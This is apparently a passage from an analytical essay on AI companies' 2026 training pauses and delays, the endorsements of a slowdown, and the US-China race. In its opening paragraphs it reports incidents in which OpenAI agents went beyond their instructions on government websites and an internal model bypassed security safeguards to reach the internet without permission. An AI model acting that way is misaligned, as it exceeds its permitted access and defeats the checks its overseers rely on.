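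About two weeks after the four leaders had spoken, OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three months, after one that followed the Hugging Face attack. Hours before the latest pause, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing cases in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, agents found information that was freely available from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

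Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, gave a different reason for OpenAI's September delay: an internal model had bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet without permission. Both reasons concern OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had also paused in July after an incident, without a chief executive's essay to prompt it. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI pauses when its agents misbehave. Altman's endorsement may have made the September pause longer or easier to announce, but an outsider can't tell.

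Rivals could learn little about OpenAI's aims from such a pause. A company that cared only about winning would also stop to fix agents that were wandering around government websites, because continuing would risk lawsuits and perhaps a ban.

### The White House and the other endorsers

The White House also produced an Accord on Super Intelligence that autumn. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that it "advocated similar steps across the industry", meaning steps like admitting embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had promised to do. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by then. Because the accord only advocated these steps, on its own it gave a developer little assurance that its rivals would let evaluators in.

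President Trump, by contrast, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Condon reported that Trump told journalists in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Musk endorsed Amodei's essay even though SpaceX had been spending more and more on AI (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). A competitor could learn more from that spending than from "Dario is right", because money is harder to take back than a post on X.

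The spending did not strictly contradict the endorsement. Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and a company that is behind can want the leaders to slow down while it catches up. The spending also does not show that SpaceX took advantage of the essay, because spending was already rising when Amodei published it.

It is unclear what, if anything, SpaceX or Google DeepMind changed after the endorsements. Spending is the largest gap in the evidence for all four companies. If one of them had quietly cut or doubled its 2027 chip orders in October, its rivals might not find out for months.

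### Six weeks and fourteen days

The announcement on 30 November was much more specific than anything the companies had said in September. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was delaying pretraining from November to January and moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. They had been working on pretraining, reinforcement learning (a later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results) and inference (running finished models). The company would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable.

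Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quoted him as saying the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". This makes the delay better evidence of Anthropic's aims than OpenAI's pauses are of OpenAI's, because a company that stopped only when it had to would have continued training.

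However, the delay probably did little to slow AI down. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gave estimates from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he belongs to. In its model, the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 6 per cent of the delay's length, although Lifland thought this was slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so its staff can keep improving the methods they will use in January.

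The waiting period would matter more if Anthropic maintained it for as long as AI was taking over AI research. Lifland also estimated the effect of the longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wanted the law to require.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

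A wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself because it is repeated for each new model, and each model helps to build the next. These are middle estimates from a wide range. The second row is also based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. Anthropic has called its 14-day wait an experiment, so the first row goes beyond what the company has promised.

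The estimate of two or three days covers the delay to dangerous capabilities and leaves out what Anthropic gives up. A product that arrives six weeks late can lose customers to a rival, even if the underlying research has barely slowed. Moving 100 skilled people off the next model may be a larger sacrifice, although Anthropic could move them back. Rivals interested in the race itself would care more about the delay to dangerous capabilities, and two or three days would do little to reassure a frightened competitor or help an opportunistic one.

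Within hours, OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the proposal would also require developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

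The essay may not have been a reply to Amodei. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, noted that it appeared on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, so OpenAI may have chosen the date long before. Lotz mentioned the training delay in September but reported no new one to match Anthropic's. Readers also can't infer much about what OpenAI plans to train in January from a limit on systems far more intelligent than people. For the near term, Altman and Brockman thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power.

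The antitrust suit over September's posts gave both companies a good reason not to offer each other matching delays. By 5 December, rivals had also had only five days to react to Anthropic's announcement, far too little time to change a training schedule in a way outsiders would notice.

### The lead over China

Amodei wrote in September that the pacing he proposed for democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". If American companies slowed down by more than that lead, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley used the same argument to oppose any slowdown, and Berkowitz observed that "no one in China" was having a similar change of heart.

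The limit makes Amodei's promise depend on a third party. Even two American developers that trusted each other completely would speed up again if a Chinese company caught up. A Chinese company could keep them slow only by staying behind, which it would have little reason to do.

But Anthropic's steps did not come near this limit. By Lifland's estimates, the training delay used up two or three days of the American lead, and the waiting period might eventually use up a few weeks. Competition with China is therefore a poor explanation for why American companies have slowed down so little, unless their lead is very short or they are saving it for a more dangerous stage.

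Others think the objection is weaker than Amodei suggests. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei that the United States has other ways to hold China back, and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the cost of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, against a tenfold American advantage in computing power. On those figures the advantage would still be about 9.8 to 1. But the estimate is for modest safety demands, so it provides little evidence about a slowdown lasting a year or more.

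Lifland had the opposite objection. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If he is right, pacing within the limit can't do enough, and the United States needs an agreement with China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to "signal seriousness to China", and then to try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that would bind both countries. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he wanted the United States to resume, as slowly as it could without losing, and look for ways to slow China down.

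Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Much of his disagreement with supporters of a pause is about how hard the safety problem is, but they also differ over how China would interpret American restraint. A pause would be credible evidence that America was not seeking dominance, because a country that was would not want to waste its lead. A Chinese government that was racing out of fear might respond by negotiating, but one that hoped to win might stall the talks while its companies caught up. America's threat to resume would limit what China could gain by stalling. The pause would also have to come from the American government, because a pause by one company would reveal little about the country's intentions while its president was boasting of "leading China by a lot" and promising to keep it that way.

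Chinese readers would find ambition as well as restraint in Amodei's essays. His plan called for coordinating with China on safety while continuing to limit its access to chips. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. If American companies promise to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead, a frightened Chinese developer would take this mostly as a sign that they intend to stay ahead.

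Few Chinese reactions are documented. The closest to an official one came in September, when Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei applauded the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. Such a hotline could prevent misunderstandings, but it doesn't slow any developer's training.

In the Chinese press, 爱范儿 covered the events of 30 November in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026). The headline means roughly that Claude has delayed training its new model, and now ChatGPT is also telling everyone to stop competing so hard. The article called the delay a plainly costly decision for a company fighting OpenAI and Google for the lead, and reported that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January. This was friendlier than the interpretation of the Fudan analysts, who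 had noted suspicions about Anthropic's plans to go public. Neither interpretation came from a company that builds models, and it is unclear whether any Chinese developer has changed its plans.

### Other reasons to back a slowdown

Amodei's statement probably determined when Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slowdown, even if the Hugging Face incident had already changed their minds. The incident could have persuaded each company separately. It explains OpenAI's summer pauses very well, and it is one of the two reasons Amodei gave for writing. He thought every frontier company should act as if the incident had been its own. But the incident had been public since July, so it does less to explain why all three rivals endorsed a slowdown on the same Saturday. More recent news could also have prompted them. A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic,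 had quit and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". However, all three rivals referred to Amodei or his essay in their posts.

Fear of regulation explains the timing about as well. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. A company with that motive would call for rules it could accept and take some modest voluntary steps, and both essays on 30 November fit that description. Sacks's suspicion of an election stunt looks weaker, since Anthropic announced its delay almost four weeks after the vote. But the pressure remained. Lotz noted that the balance of power in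 Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing.

Plans to sell shares suggest different conclusions for different companies. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion. The September essay may have helped to sell the shares by making the company look both powerful and responsible. The delay can't have helped, because Anthropic announced it 11 days after the sale. A cynic would reply that this was the safest time to announce it, because Anthropic already had the money. The sale also increased Anthropic's ability to race just as it was promising to hold back, because the money could buy a great many chips.

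OpenAI decided not to list its shares in 2026. Altman said in an interview that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. If that was the real reason, postponing the listing was a much larger sacrifice than endorsing an essay. But companies also postpone share sales for ordinary financial reasons, and Altman was not responding to Amodei's essay, because he gave the interview the day before Amodei published it.

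The last explanation is that Anthropic was ahead and wanted to stay there. A leader gains from a rule that slows everyone equally, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This motive fits the September essay better than the November delay, since a leader that slows down alone loses ground. By Lifland's figures, it loses so little that the delay might still be worthwhile to win support for a law that binds everyone. But self-interest can't easily explain why the other companies agreed, unless they expected the leader to slow down more than they themselves did or cared about something besides their position.

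Amodei admitted in November that there was "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy. He believed that a leading company can do more to raise its competitors' safety standards, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz said more harshly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead by example, so others both race and follow its example. If he is right, Anthropic's rivals may give more weight to its position in the race than to anything it writes about slowing down.

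### How the four views fared

Scholars who think that clear statements calm races would have expected rivals to welcome Amodei's essay and then slow down. Rivals welcomed it within hours, and OpenAI paused training two weeks later. But OpenAI had also paused before the essay, and both times it blamed its own agents. The September statements were also unclear. Nobody had defined "slow", so a developer that read all four still did not know when its rivals would next train a model or how large it would be. The first proper test of this view came on 30 November, when Anthropic named a month.

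The opposite worry, that open restraint encourages opportunists, has little support so far. SpaceX was spending more on AI, but the increase began before Amodei's essay. Anyone who wanted to exploit the delay would have started in December, and the results might not be visible until the spring.

Events in 2026 barely tested the economists' idea that ambition deters competitors. No company is known to have cut back because SpaceX was spending more. Anthropic slowed down in November, but Amodei gave security and alignment as his reasons. Even if a rival had forecast that it would soon overtake Anthropic, Dixit's model gives no reason to think the forecast would have deterred anyone, because a company loses little by missing its forecast.

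The sceptics' case is strongest on conduct. Most of the restraint in these months followed an incident at the company concerned, and no rival is known to have cancelled or postponed a training run because of what another company said. The sceptics are less convincing about public statements, because Musk had refused to join earlier calls for a slowdown but joined this one within an hour, so statements can at least change what rivals are willing to say in public. Anthropic's delay is also a difficulty for the sceptics, since it partly carried out what Amodei had called for in September. It does not refute them, because their claim is about whether rivals respond, and in early December the rivals had not yet made their decisions for January.
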